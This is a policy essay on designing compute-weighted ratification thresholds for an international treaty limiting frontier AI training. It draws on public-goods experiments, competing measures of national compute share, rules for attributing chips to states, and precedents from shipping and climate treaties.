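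*Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power* reaches a related result for committees. Weighting each group's vote by its stake is efficient, but when membership is voluntary, the groups with the least reason to cooperate must get more weight than that. If the committee cannot enforce its decisions, some groups may even need a veto. State A in the table similarly has the least to gain from full participation, so the treaty's terms have to accommodate it.

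An earlier paper gives more reason to think that negotiators can set the threshold without precise estimates of costs and benefits. In *Creating a good atmosphere*, a study of climate treaties, Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) found that the best ratification level changes fairly little with circumstances. They also found that a large number of countries may improve the prospects for a treaty, but this is less helpful for AI because only a few countries develop frontier models.

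### What happened in laboratory groups

Economists have tested minimum participation rules by paying volunteers, mostly students, to play games with the same structure. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund put 72 people into groups of six for 20 rounds. In each round the group voted on a minimum, and the number with the most votes became the rule. Members then had a minute to join or decline, and could see how many others had already joined. Contributing cost 10 and typically returned 4.5 to everyone in the group, so three contributors were enough to make joining profitable.

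When every contribution added to the benefit, the minimums worked well. Groups chose a minimum of six in 86 of 120 rounds, and all six members joined in 82 of those. Overall, players earned 87.5 percent of the maximum possible. In three earlier experiments with similar incentives but no minimum, the figures were 22, 57.9 and 60.5 percent, although those experiments differed in other ways too.

The results were much worse when contributions beyond the third added nothing, which made it efficient for three players to contribute and three to free-ride. Groups adopted a minimum of three in 59 rounds, but enough players joined in only 28 of them. In 18 of the 31 failures, the person who blocked the agreement had voted for a minimum of three. With equal payoffs, a blocker gave up a gain of 3.5 and denied the free-riders 13.5 each.

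McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of inequality. The US Senate had a similar objection to Kyoto, that developing countries had no targets. Each set of 120 rounds came from only six groups, but the pattern appeared again in a later version of the experiment that reshuffled the groups between rounds.

*Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) tested whether an easier threshold leads to more agreements. The study assigned 196 people to groups of four, which played ten rounds under one of three fixed rules. Each player had 20 units, and each unit contributed returned 0.4 to every member of the group. If three players contributed all their units, they ended up with 24 each, while the fourth, who contributed nothing, had 44. If all four contributed everything, they had 32 each.

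| Rule | Agreements of four | Agreements of three | Total | Average contribution (out of 20) |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| All four must join | 57% | 0% | 57% | 13.6 |
| Three must join | 9% | 35% | 44% | 9.3 |
| All four, then three if that fails | 35% | 18% | 53% | 12.4 |

The easier threshold did not produce more agreements, and the differences between the totals were not statistically significant. People were less willing to join when the group could manage without them. The third rule resembles a treaty whose members lower the threshold after a large state refuses. This rule led to fewer four-member agreements than strict unanimity did, though average contributions were not significantly lower.

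Gerber and colleagues also doubt that dislike of inequality was widespread, since many groups accepted an agreement that exempted one player. In *Not It*, McEvoy points to a more selfish motive. When free-riding is more profitable, players rush to opt out first and leave the others to meet the threshold.

Agreements formed less often with a higher threshold in the experiment by McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues. The rate was 96.2 percent with a minimum of three out of ten, and fell to 61.5 percent when the experimenters raised the minimum to six and the cost to about 15. Because both changed together, the higher threshold may explain only part of the drop.

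In another version, players could join and then cheat. The expected fine for cheating was 4.8, more than the 4 gained, but 31.6 percent of members cheated anyway. Requiring all ten players to join increased the number of agreements and total contributions, but the rate of cheating stayed about the same. A government could likewise ratify an AI treaty to bring its rivals under the limits and then secretly break those limits itself, and a ratification threshold would not prevent this.

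Together, the experiments favour requiring everyone whose restraint matters to join, rather than only some of them. How far this applies to treaties is less clear. Unanimity is easier among four students than among 190 governments, but a weighted threshold may need only a handful of states, which is closer to the size of these groups. The largest inequality that McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund tested was between players who received 5 from each contribution and players who received 4, which is far smaller than the differences in compute between countries.

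### The cost of waiting and the risk of weak terms

A high threshold can delay benefits that a smaller group could have secured at once. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much the additional members contribute and how long the agreement remains useful. Suppose the ten-state agreement from the beginning of the section produced its benefits every year. Three states would produce 69 units a year immediately, and all ten would produce 230 a year once they had joined. Waiting for all ten would produce more in total if the wait took less than 70 percent of the period in which the treaty mattered, or less than three and a half years for a treaty that mattered for five.

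This calculation favors waiting because it assumes that the ten states eventually join. If there were only an even chance of that, and failure meant no treaty, the acceptable wait would fall to two years. The short useful life is a particular problem for AI, since a limit on training compute may be obsolete by the time a slow ratification ends. Kyoto's emissions condition alone delayed the protocol's entry into force by about two and a half years.

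Negotiators may also weaken the obligations to persuade reluctant states to ratify, as governments did when they gave Japan and Russia larger forest allowances under the Kyoto Protocol. Reaching a threshold of 80 percent of world compute would achieve little if states did it by setting the limit above any training run they planned.

Evidence from past treaties suggests that stricter terms deter ratification less than one might expect. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* examined more than 200 global environmental treaties since 1950 and found that more specific obligations reduced ratification slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect either.

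This is limited reassurance for an AI agreement, because specific obligations can still be undemanding and the data cover only treaties that governments were willing to adopt. If negotiators had already removed the terms that would have kept countries out, the remaining terms would seem to do little harm to participation.

### Which AI obligations depend on other states

An obligation needs no threshold when c/b is below 1, because a state's own action then brings it more benefit than cost, even if it acts alone. Making such an obligation wait for other ratifications only delays it.

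The case for waiting is clearest for limits on training. A state that caps its largest training runs gives up capability, and it may get little safety in return if its rivals carry on. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States stopped for a year and China kept its pace, China would finish about five months ahead. In Finke's own, more favourable scenario, the NATO states and China accept a compute cap, and only countries with much less capability remain outside. Even then, an outsider could acquire enough chips to train at the limit and catch up with the members.

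Finke thinks that a non-member with a realistic chance of overtaking the members could count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which can justify withdrawal under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. He recommends requiring four months' notice for withdrawal, roughly as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. A training limit therefore needs wide coverage for as long as it lasts, but a ratification threshold applies only at the start.

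Incident reporting and domestic testing depend much less on other countries. A government that learns about a dangerous failure at one of its own companies can act even if foreign governments don't collect the same reports. Several governments have introduced such measures without a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues note that President Biden's 2023 executive order imposed reporting requirements on developers training models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They also list AI safety institutes or similar bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Many such institutes work on methods for testing models.

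Testing becomes more like a training limit when a bad result can stop development. The audits in Scholefield and colleagues' proposed treaty would be useful to a country acting alone, but pauses would put its companies behind foreign competitors that faced no such rule. The researchers cite this kind of competitive pressure as one reason to prefer international rules to domestic ones. A compute-weighted threshold therefore makes more sense for pauses and training limits than for a whole treaty, and drafters could let the reporting duties start earlier.

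It is uncertain how much coverage a training limit would need. A simple model posted on an online forum in August 2026 illustrates what the answer depends on, using one AI developer deciding whether to join an international scheme. The value of membership rises linearly with the share of the world's frontier AI capacity that the scheme covers, from 0 at no coverage to 0.80 at full coverage. Following the rules reduces the developer's payoff by 0.20. A 6 percent chance of a mistaken sanction, which would mean a loss of 1.46, reduces the expected payoff by about another 0.09. The developer therefore gains from joining once coverage exceeds 0.29 divided by 0.80, or about 36 percent.

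The values are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If following the rules cost 0.30 instead of 0.20, the developer would need 48 percent coverage. The model also covers only a single decision and leaves out how one developer's choice affects the others.

For a treaty, a more serious limitation is that the model assumes outsiders get no benefit, however many others join. That may be reasonable for a scheme whose main benefit is market access, which it can deny to non-members, but not for a training limit that makes everyone safer. Outsiders gain from the members' restraint under such a limit, so they have less reason to join as coverage grows. The model also counts capacity as covered only if the scheme can credibly verify it. Ratification brings a state's compute under the treaty's rules, but inspectors may be unable to reach some of it, so a treaty ratified by states with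 36 percent of compute could cover well under 36 percent in the model's sense.

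## Choosing the quantity to weigh

Training limits and pauses need wide coverage more than other obligations do, so an AI treaty would ideally weight each state by its ability to carry out the training the treaty restricts. Nobody measures that ability directly, but drafters could instead use installed compute, data-centre power, annual chip output, frontier training compute, the number of large models or the number of leading developers. China's share ranges from zero to almost half, depending on which measure they choose and how they count it.

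Outsiders have to be able to estimate the chosen quantity without inspectors, and governments shouldn't be able to manipulate it easily. A government that wants more say over when the treaty takes effect has a reason to overstate its share. If the same figures would later set its limits, it might prefer to hide chips.

### Installed compute

The H100-equivalent is defined in more than one way. MIRI's draft treaty compares chips at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision by the H100's, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The two methods agree for most older Nvidia chips because those chips, like the H100, run about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov puts this ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. A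 Rubin chip would therefore count for 2.2 times as many H100-equivalents under the 8-bit definition as under the 16-bit one, which favours whoever buys the newest Nvidia hardware. Both definitions leave out memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

A bigger problem is that most AI chips are not used to build frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025, although they were probably the five with the most. The other chips run recommender systems, image and video generators, smaller companies' language models and much else.

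Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives newer median estimates for the five companies, which add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38 percent of the world total if 16 million were running at the time, and 51 percent if 12 million were. Chip makers had sold about 20 million, but installation takes time, so drafters would have to specify whether uninstalled chips count. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025 and the rest to serve its users. If the other four divided theirs the same way, frontier development took about a fifth to a quarter of the world's compute.

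A state with many chips may therefore do little of what the treaty restricts. But chips can quickly be put to a different use. In 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. A state whose chips are used to recommend videos today could presumably switch many of them to training if its rivals held back, which is a reason for a treaty that limits training to count that capacity.

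The leading labs' share of the world's compute may also rise. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together began with 20 percent of the total and these growth rates continued, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. The fourfold rate may be too high for OpenAI, since Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the growth of its spending at only threefold a year.

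Outsiders can estimate installed compute reasonably well, because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and shipments leave customs records. Epoch AI concluded from this evidence that the United States had acquired 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Faking a large share would still be expensive, because old chips count for little and new ones cost a lot.

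### Data-centre power

Power capacity, in gigawatts, is easier to observe than chips because large data centres need substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. However, power capacity is a worse guide to computing capacity. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts for AI equipment. The campus is one of China's largest AI data centres, but has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

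Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, gives China around 5 percent of world compute in H100-equivalents but 11.5 percent in gigawatts. These figures imply that Chinese-owned chips do about 40 percent as much computing per watt as everyone else's. Under a 90 percent threshold, the treaty could take effect without China if shares were measured by computing capacity, because the other states would hold about 95 percent. If shares were measured by power, the other states would hold 88.5 percent, and the treaty could not take effect without China.

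The forecast draws both shares from Epoch's ownership dataset. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) describes that dataset as a breakdown by company and type of customer, built from company disclosures and analysts' estimates, so the national shares are probably Europe 2031's own calculation. Using customs records, Epoch later estimated China's share at about 10 percent by performance and 18 percent by number of chips, as 何 reported, so the choice of data can evidently matter as much as the choice of unit. Smuggled chips may explain part of the gap between 5 and 10 percent, because company disclosures would tend to miss them.

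Weighting states by power would also favour those with old or inefficient hardware. OpenAI's data-centre power roughly tripled in 2025 while its compute more than quadrupled, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Under a power-weighted clause, a state would gain nothing by upgrading its chips without adding power, but it might gain a lot by building data centres and leaving them half empty. Power data are probably more useful for checking a government's claims about its chips than for setting the weights.

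### Annual chip output

Chip output measures the supply of new computing power. It is the easiest quantity to observe at the source, because one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip at its plants in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But if chips counted for the place that makes them, Taiwan would hold nearly the whole total. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state that could ratify, so the threshold might be impossible to reach.

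If chips counted for the country that designs them, the United States would dominate, since Nvidia alone accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute and Google and Amazon for much of the rest. If they counted for the buyer's country, weighting by chip output would give results close to weighting by installed compute, because most installed compute is recent. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70 percent of the computing power at the end of any year was added during that year.

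One year's purchases would still fluctuate more than the stock. The American share was 78 percent in the first half of 2026, six points above its share since 2022. A government could also raise its weight by bringing orders forward into the year used to set the weights. Output tracks future capability, so it would suit an agreement on chip production or exports better than one on training.

### Frontier training compute

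Frontier training compute comes closest to what a training limit restricts. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* shows what a weight based on it might look like. For each year, it adds up the estimated training compute of the models that Epoch lists as notable, splitting a multinational model equally among its countries. The United States and China account for nearly all of the total.

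The sum includes only models with a compute estimate, so a developer could reduce its country's share by publishing less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. When Epoch lacks direct figures, it sometimes works backwards from benchmark scores, so part of the sum reflects capability rather than a separate measure of compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the training compute for Anthropic's models have typically been too high.

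Companies could supply the figures themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes metrics that would let the public follow development inside the labs, and includes a snapshot of how the company divides its own compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that every company log all its computing by type of work. They argue that additional auditing could hold errors to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That might be accurate enough for a ratification clause, but governments would have to set up the audits before the treaty existed.

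The definition of training matters too. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Developers also use existing models to write training data for new ones, and leaving this out of the definition would encourage them to do more of it. Annual totals are also sensitive to timing because there are few large runs. Anthropic, for example, has postponed pretraining its next model until January 2027, which would be enough to exclude that run from a 2026 total.

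Even accurate compute figures would be a limited guide to capability. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN reported a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. backslashN called this bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov replied that the strongest Claude models could still have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most", and that the question is how much compute dangerous capabilities require.

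Efficiency gains explain how a frontier model can need so little compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and relates it to training compute, F, with the formula C = k log F + b, where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. The paper estimates k at 0.168 from families of models trained with the same recipe at different sizes, and finds that b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

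That estimate comes from only three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and the plausible range is from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend heavily on scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, algorithms may have become only 20 times more efficient over ten years, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times.

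Algorithmic progress distorts a weighted threshold only when it is uneven, because only relative shares matter. If every developer's algorithms improved sixfold, the shares would be as good a guide as before. But at sixfold a year, a developer six months ahead of its rivals needs only about 40 percent as much compute for the same result, so the clause would give its country less than half the weight its capability warrants. Ho and colleagues estimate that the leading labs are within about a year of each other, and more likely within a few months.

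### Counting large models

A treaty could instead count the models above a line such as 10²⁶ FLOP and credit each to a state. This needs less precise data than adding up their compute, since an estimate that is wrong by half would not change whether a model far above the line is counted. But the count is sensitive to efficiency gains, which relative shares can absorb. If compute requirements fall sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 2.8 × 10²⁴ two years later. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would already fall below the line.

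The count would also be easy to inflate. A government that wanted more weight could encourage its companies to train several mediocre models just over the threshold. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁸ operations in a year at a third of full speed, enough for some 180 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

Nobody publishes an agreed count of this kind, but Stanford HAI's count of notable models suggests which countries would benefit. Of the 95 models that Epoch identified in 2025, 50 came from the United States, 30 from China and five from South Korea. Epoch's criteria for a notable model include scientific advances, historical significance and citations, so some of these models are probably small. China's 32 percent of the count is several times its share of installed compute. Ten more Chinese models would have raised its share of the count to 38 percent.

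### Counting leading developers

Only a few companies build frontier models, so a clause could require ratification by the states that host, say, four of the five leading developers. This would closely track the conduct the agreement restricts and need no secret data, but somebody would have to decide which developers are leading.

Epoch AI's five organisations by compute are all American if Google DeepMind is counted under its parent company. The top five by notable models released in 2025 were OpenAI (19), Google (12), Alibaba (11), Anthropic (7) and xAI (5), which would give China one place. Lowering the threshold to three models expands the list to six American organisations, six Chinese and one South Korean. These include Tsinghua University and the University of Illinois, and Illinois released as many notable models as Meta. An expert panel could exclude such cases, but governments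 would know in advance whom each exclusion helped.

| Quantity | United States (%) | China (%) |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Installed compute, from ownership data | – | about 5 |
| AI computing power acquired since 2022, from customs records | 72 | about 10 |
| Data-centre power, from ownership data | – | 11.5 |
| Number of AI chips | – | about 18 |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 53 | 32 |
| Five developers with the most compute | 100 | 0 |
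| Thirteen developers with at least three notable models in 2025 | 46 | 46 |

A short list also gives each company on it a large share of the weight. With five developers, a company that moved abroad would take 20 percentage points with it, whereas moving 100,000 H100-equivalents out of 16 million would shift shares of installed compute by 0.6 points. If a list had four American companies and one Chinese one, a merger of two of the American companies would cut the American share from 80 to 75 percent without changing what anyone could train. Splitting a company in two would do the reverse, so a government could gain weight through a corporate reorganisation.

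Developers also overtake one another faster than states ratify treaties. Epoch AI's median estimates put OpenAI slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in compute at the end of 2025, but the range for DeepMind, 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, contains the entire range for OpenAI. A list of leading developers fixed at signature could be out of date within a year, but if the list changed, ratifying states would be unsure how close they were to the threshold.

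For a treaty that limits training, installed compute is probably the least bad of the six quantities. It overstates the role of states that use their chips for other things, but outsiders can check it, no single company's decision changes it much, and a state cannot raise its share without buying chips.

### Weighing two quantities in one clause

Drafters need not rely on one quantity. The Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling, which a diplomatic conference adopted in May 2009, weighed both shipping and recycling. IMO's *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force*, from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, lists three conditions:

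- At least 15 states have joined.
- Their merchant fleets make up at least 40 percent of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of ships' internal volume.
- Their ship recycling capacity is at least 3 percent of the gross tonnage of their own fleets.

The convention would take effect 24 months after states met all three conditions. It regulates the design and operation of ships as well as the yards that break them up, so a treaty among shipping states alone would have covered few yards. Almost all recycling takes place in Bangladesh, China, India, Pakistan and Türkiye, according to IMO's *Recycling of ships and the Hong Kong Convention*. The recycling condition gave those five countries influence that their fleets might not have given them.

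States met the conditions on 26 June 2023, when Bangladesh, which has one of the world's largest ship recycling industries, and Liberia, which has one of the largest fleets, both joined. The convention entered into force on 26 June 2025, sixteen years after adoption. The fixed waiting period accounts for two of those years, but the two weights may not have caused the other fourteen. IMO describes ratification by recycling countries as complex, involving many ministries and industry groups, and a treaty that named those countries would have faced the same difficulty. SWZ Maritime's *Hong Kong Convention for ship recycling enters into force* (2025) notes that several recycling countries were already applying the technical standards voluntarily.

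The recycling condition compared the members' recycling with their own combined fleet instead of the world's, so a new member with many ships and no recycling yards made it harder to meet. The ship classification company Bureau Veritas put the 22 members' fleets at 45.81 percent of world tonnage and their recycling volume at 23.8 million gross tonnage, or 3.31 percent of their combined fleet. That implies a combined fleet of about 720 million gross tonnage. If another state with 5 percent of world tonnage and no recycling had joined beforehand, the ratio would have been just under the required 3 percent, and the accessions of Bangladesh and Liberia would not have been enough to meet the condition.

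This made some sense, since members needed enough yards for their ships. An AI treaty might similarly require that inspectors be able to monitor a set share of the members' chips. But if members had 10 million H100-equivalents, 6 million of them open to inspection, a new member with 4 million closed to inspection would cut the share from 60 to 43 percent. Ratification by a large state could then delay the treaty's entry into force. Measuring both quantities against world totals avoids this, because no ratification can lower either share.

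Adding a second quantity did not fix another weakness of tonnage, which is that it counts for the state whose flag a ship flies, and owners can change flags. Offshore Energy's *Global ship recycling rules go live with Hong Kong Convention* cites a campaign group's study in which up to 80 percent of the old ships scrapped in 2024 flew flags of convenience, some after re-flagging.

A second quantity is most useful when it brings in a state that the first would leave out. Suppose an AI treaty required ratification by states with 70 percent of installed compute. It could take effect without China but not without the United States. If it also required ratification by states that had produced 70 percent of notable models, China would have to join too, because all other countries combined produced only about 68 percent of them in 2025. That margin is thin, and a model count is easy to inflate, so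 negotiators who wanted both countries might find it simpler to name them in the treaty.

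## Deciding which state each chip or developer counts for

A chip can sit in one country, belong to a company from another and run a model for a customer from a third, so even an exact count of the world's chips does not give national shares. A weighted clause also needs an attribution rule, which decides which state's share a chip, data centre or developer counts towards. Rough estimates suggest that the choice of rule could move the American share by about 20 percentage points.

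### Four rules and one data centre

Drafters could credit a chip to any of four states:

- the state where the chip sits
- the home state of the company that owns it
- the home state of the customer renting it
- the state with the legal power to regulate it or switch it off

Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia with 160,000 H100-equivalents, which is 1 percent of a world total of 16 million, and rents all of it to a French developer. That 1 percent counts for Malaysia under a location rule, for the United States under an owner rule and for France under a customer rule.

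Several states can have legal power over the same chips. If a French developer uses a US-owned data center in Malaysia, Malaysia could cut off the electricity, the United States could give orders to the owner, and France could forbid the developer to train a model there. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, explain that international law lets a state claim authority over what happens on its territory and over what its own companies do abroad. Whether a claim gives a government real control depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements with other governments. The United States also has leverage over the hardware through export controls, since every AI project whose chips the researchers could identify used American designs.

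If the clause let all three states count the data centre, their ratifications would add three percentage points toward the threshold for one percentage point of compute. Enough cases like this could bring a treaty into force well before its members held the required share.

### What the choice does to national shares

A location rule would spread weight fairly widely. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 132 cloud regions (clusters of large connected data centres) with AI chips, across 33 countries. Ownership is far more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The figure is approximate because the data do not capture every owner.

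Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. They found that American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of the total investment value, which they used as a proxy for computing capacity. They combined this with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's capacity is in the United States. American authority could then cover 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76 percent of the world's capacity.

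The same figures show how different clauses would count ratifications, if American companies operate everything in the United States:

| A chip counts once these states ratify | Only the United States ratifies (%) | Every other state ratifies (%) |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Its host | 54 | 46 |
| Its operator's home state | 76 | 24 |
| Either of them | 76 | 46 |
| Both of them | 54 | 24 |

The "either" and "both" versions count each chip only once, but they need a list of chips by host and operator, because adding up national shares no longer works. If each state could claim everything within its legal reach, the United States would have 76 percent and the other states together at least 46 percent, for a total of at least 122 percent.

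These numbers show only the rough size of the problem. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment value, and their data end in 2024. They also warn that their estimate of American reach may be too high, because China publishes little about its data centres.

### Which rule fits which obligation

Inspections require the consent of the state where the chips are located. If the United States ratified and Malaysia did not, the US government could tell an American company with chips in Malaysia to cooperate, but inspectors would still need Malaysia's permission to enter the country. Counting chips by location therefore measures how much compute the ratifying states can open to inspectors.

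Licensing works through companies. Requiring cloud providers to keep records or check what their customers train would fit an owner rule, or an operator rule where the owner and operator differ. Licensing developers fits the customer rule better, because a developer's home government can fine the company or withdraw its licence no matter where the company rents chips.

Limits on training need the authority of both the host state and the developer's home state. The host can shut down a data centre, but the developer may rent another one abroad. The developer's home state can ban the training run everywhere, but it may not find out about the run. A treaty could reasonably put duties on all three of the host, the chip owner's home state and the developer's home state. These overlapping duties would close loopholes, but the ratification clause should still count each chip only once, because counting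 it for several states would make coverage look larger than it is.

Every rule also creates an incentive to move chips or their ownership. Under a location rule, a country with no serious AI developer could gain weight by attracting foreign data centres, and companies could build new ones in countries that planned to stay out of the agreement. But construction takes months and is hard to hide. Under an owner rule, a company could transfer its chips to a foreign subsidiary without moving any hardware. The clause could prevent this by counting a subsidiary's chips toward the parent company's state, though the parent might move too.

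The customer rule is the easiest to manipulate, because a developer can sign a lease through a foreign affiliate or a reseller. It is also awkward to apply to a data centre that serves thousands of customers, or to chips that nobody is renting. But an owner rule can leave out the companies that matter most to a training limit, because most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI.

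### The dispute over Liberia and Panama

Shipping had a similar problem in the 1950s. Liberia and Panama let ships owned entirely by foreigners fly their flags, as De Bandt (1961) described in *L'aspect juridique des "Pavillons de complaisance"*. Both countries therefore had large registered fleets but owned few of the ships.

This became a legal dispute in January 1959, when the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), now the IMO, elected its first Maritime Safety Committee. IMCO's founding convention required at least eight of the committee's fourteen members to be "the largest ship-owning nations". A list based on Lloyd's Register of Shipping ranked Liberia third and Panama eighth by registered tonnage. The assembly voted on the countries one by one, rejected Liberia by 14 votes to 11 and Panama by 14 to 9, and gave seats to the countries ranked ninth and tenth instead.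 On Liberia's proposal, it then asked the International Court of Justice whether the committee was lawful.

The International Court of Justice's *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960) sets out both sides of the dispute over Liberia and Panama. Their opponents argued that the word "elected" gave the assembly a choice, and that it could reject a country without an important interest in maritime safety. Britain and the Netherlands added that "ship-owning nations" had no technical meaning, so the assembly could consider who really owned the ships. Norway suggested taking the tonnage under a country's flag, subtracting what foreigners owned and adding what the country's nationals had registered elsewhere. Some also argued that a ship needed a "genuine link" with its flag state.

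Liberia and Panama, with American support, replied that the convention reserved the eight seats for the countries with the most registered tonnage, so the assembly only had to read the list. The American representative also objected to excluding two countries that together had 15 percent of the world's active fleet.

The Court held, by nine votes to five, that IMCO had not formed the committee lawfully. The convention said that the eight members "shall be" the largest ship-owning nations, and this guarantee would mean little if the assembly could decide which nations qualified. The drafting history supported this reading. Earlier drafts had reserved nine of twelve seats for the largest ship-owning nations, and although India and others got that majority reduced, no draft let the assembly exclude any of those nations.

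The Court gave several reasons for counting ships by registration rather than ownership. The nationality of every shareholder would be hard to establish, and Britain's own representative had called that criterion unnecessarily complicated. IMCO already used registered tonnage to divide its expenses among members, and earlier shipping treaties treated a ship as belonging to the country that registered it. The committee also needed the cooperation of states with jurisdiction over large fleets, because those states would have to carry out its recommendations.

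The Court also relied on the convention's entry-into-force clause, which required 21 states to join, including seven with at least a million gross tons of shipping each. When states met this condition in March 1958, nobody asked whether to adjust the tonnage for foreign ownership. The Court described registered tonnage in that clause as an automatic criterion and thought the drafters were unlikely to have meant a different measure in the article on the committee. In dissent, Judge Moreno Quintana argued that ownership reflected economic reality better than registration did.

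IMCO's *Report on Request by the First Assembly for an Advisory Opinion* (1961) records that in April 1961 the assembly dissolved the committee, formed a new one in line with the Court's interpretation of the convention, and confirmed the old committee's measures. Liberia got a seat but Panama did not, presumably because other members' fleets had overtaken its own. Governments later restored some of their discretion through IMCO's *Amendment to the Convention on the Intergovernmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1965), which let them choose eight members from among the ten largest shipowning states.

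The opinion interpreted one phrase in one convention, so it would not bind the drafters of an AI treaty to any particular rule. But it suggests that if they wrote only "each state's compute", a court might prefer the measure that was easiest to apply, even if that gave weight to states with little real control. IMCO could repair its mistake with a resolution. A dispute over whether a training limit had entered into force would do more damage, because some governments would consider themselves bound while their rivals kept training without the limit.

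Chips have no register like Lloyd's Register for ships, so they cannot be assigned to states by registration in exactly the same way. Counting each chip for the state where it is located is probably the best default for a treaty that limits training and relies on inspections. This assigns almost every chip to a single state, and the host state has the physical access needed for enforcement. The main drawback is that it understates American influence over data centres abroad.

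### Cases that need their own rule

The European Union could ratify alongside its members, which would count the same chips twice. The Montreal, Kyoto and Paris agreements all prevented this. The official table of shares for Paris, UNFCCC's *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21*, lists the EU at 12.08 percent of emissions, with a footnote that these do not count in addition to its members' emissions. When the EU joined in October 2016, only the emissions of the seven members that had completed their own ratification counted (Yeo, 2016, *Paris Agreement on climate change to ‘enter into force’*). Those seven accounted for 4.57 percent.

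An AI treaty might need a different rule, because the EU may ratify before its members, as it did with the Council of Europe convention. Under the Paris approach, the EU's ratification would add no compute until its members ratified too. This makes sense for inspections if national governments control access to the sites. For rules that the EU can impose on companies throughout its territory, the clause could instead credit the EU with all its members' compute and then ignore their separate ratifications.

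Taiwan is harder, because it probably could not ratify. The Paris table has no row for it, and *The People's Republic of China's Fourth National Communication on Climate Change*, by China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment, leaves out information about Taiwan. Taiwan's emissions were therefore left out of both the total and every state's share. Drafters could treat its chips the same way. If Taiwan had 2 percent of world compute, leaving it out would raise another state's share from 50 to 51 percent. Counting the chips for China would give Beijing weight for data centres that it could not open to inspectors. An owner rule would count American-owned sites in Taiwan for the United States, but Richardson and colleagues name Taiwan among the places with large data-centre investments and no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

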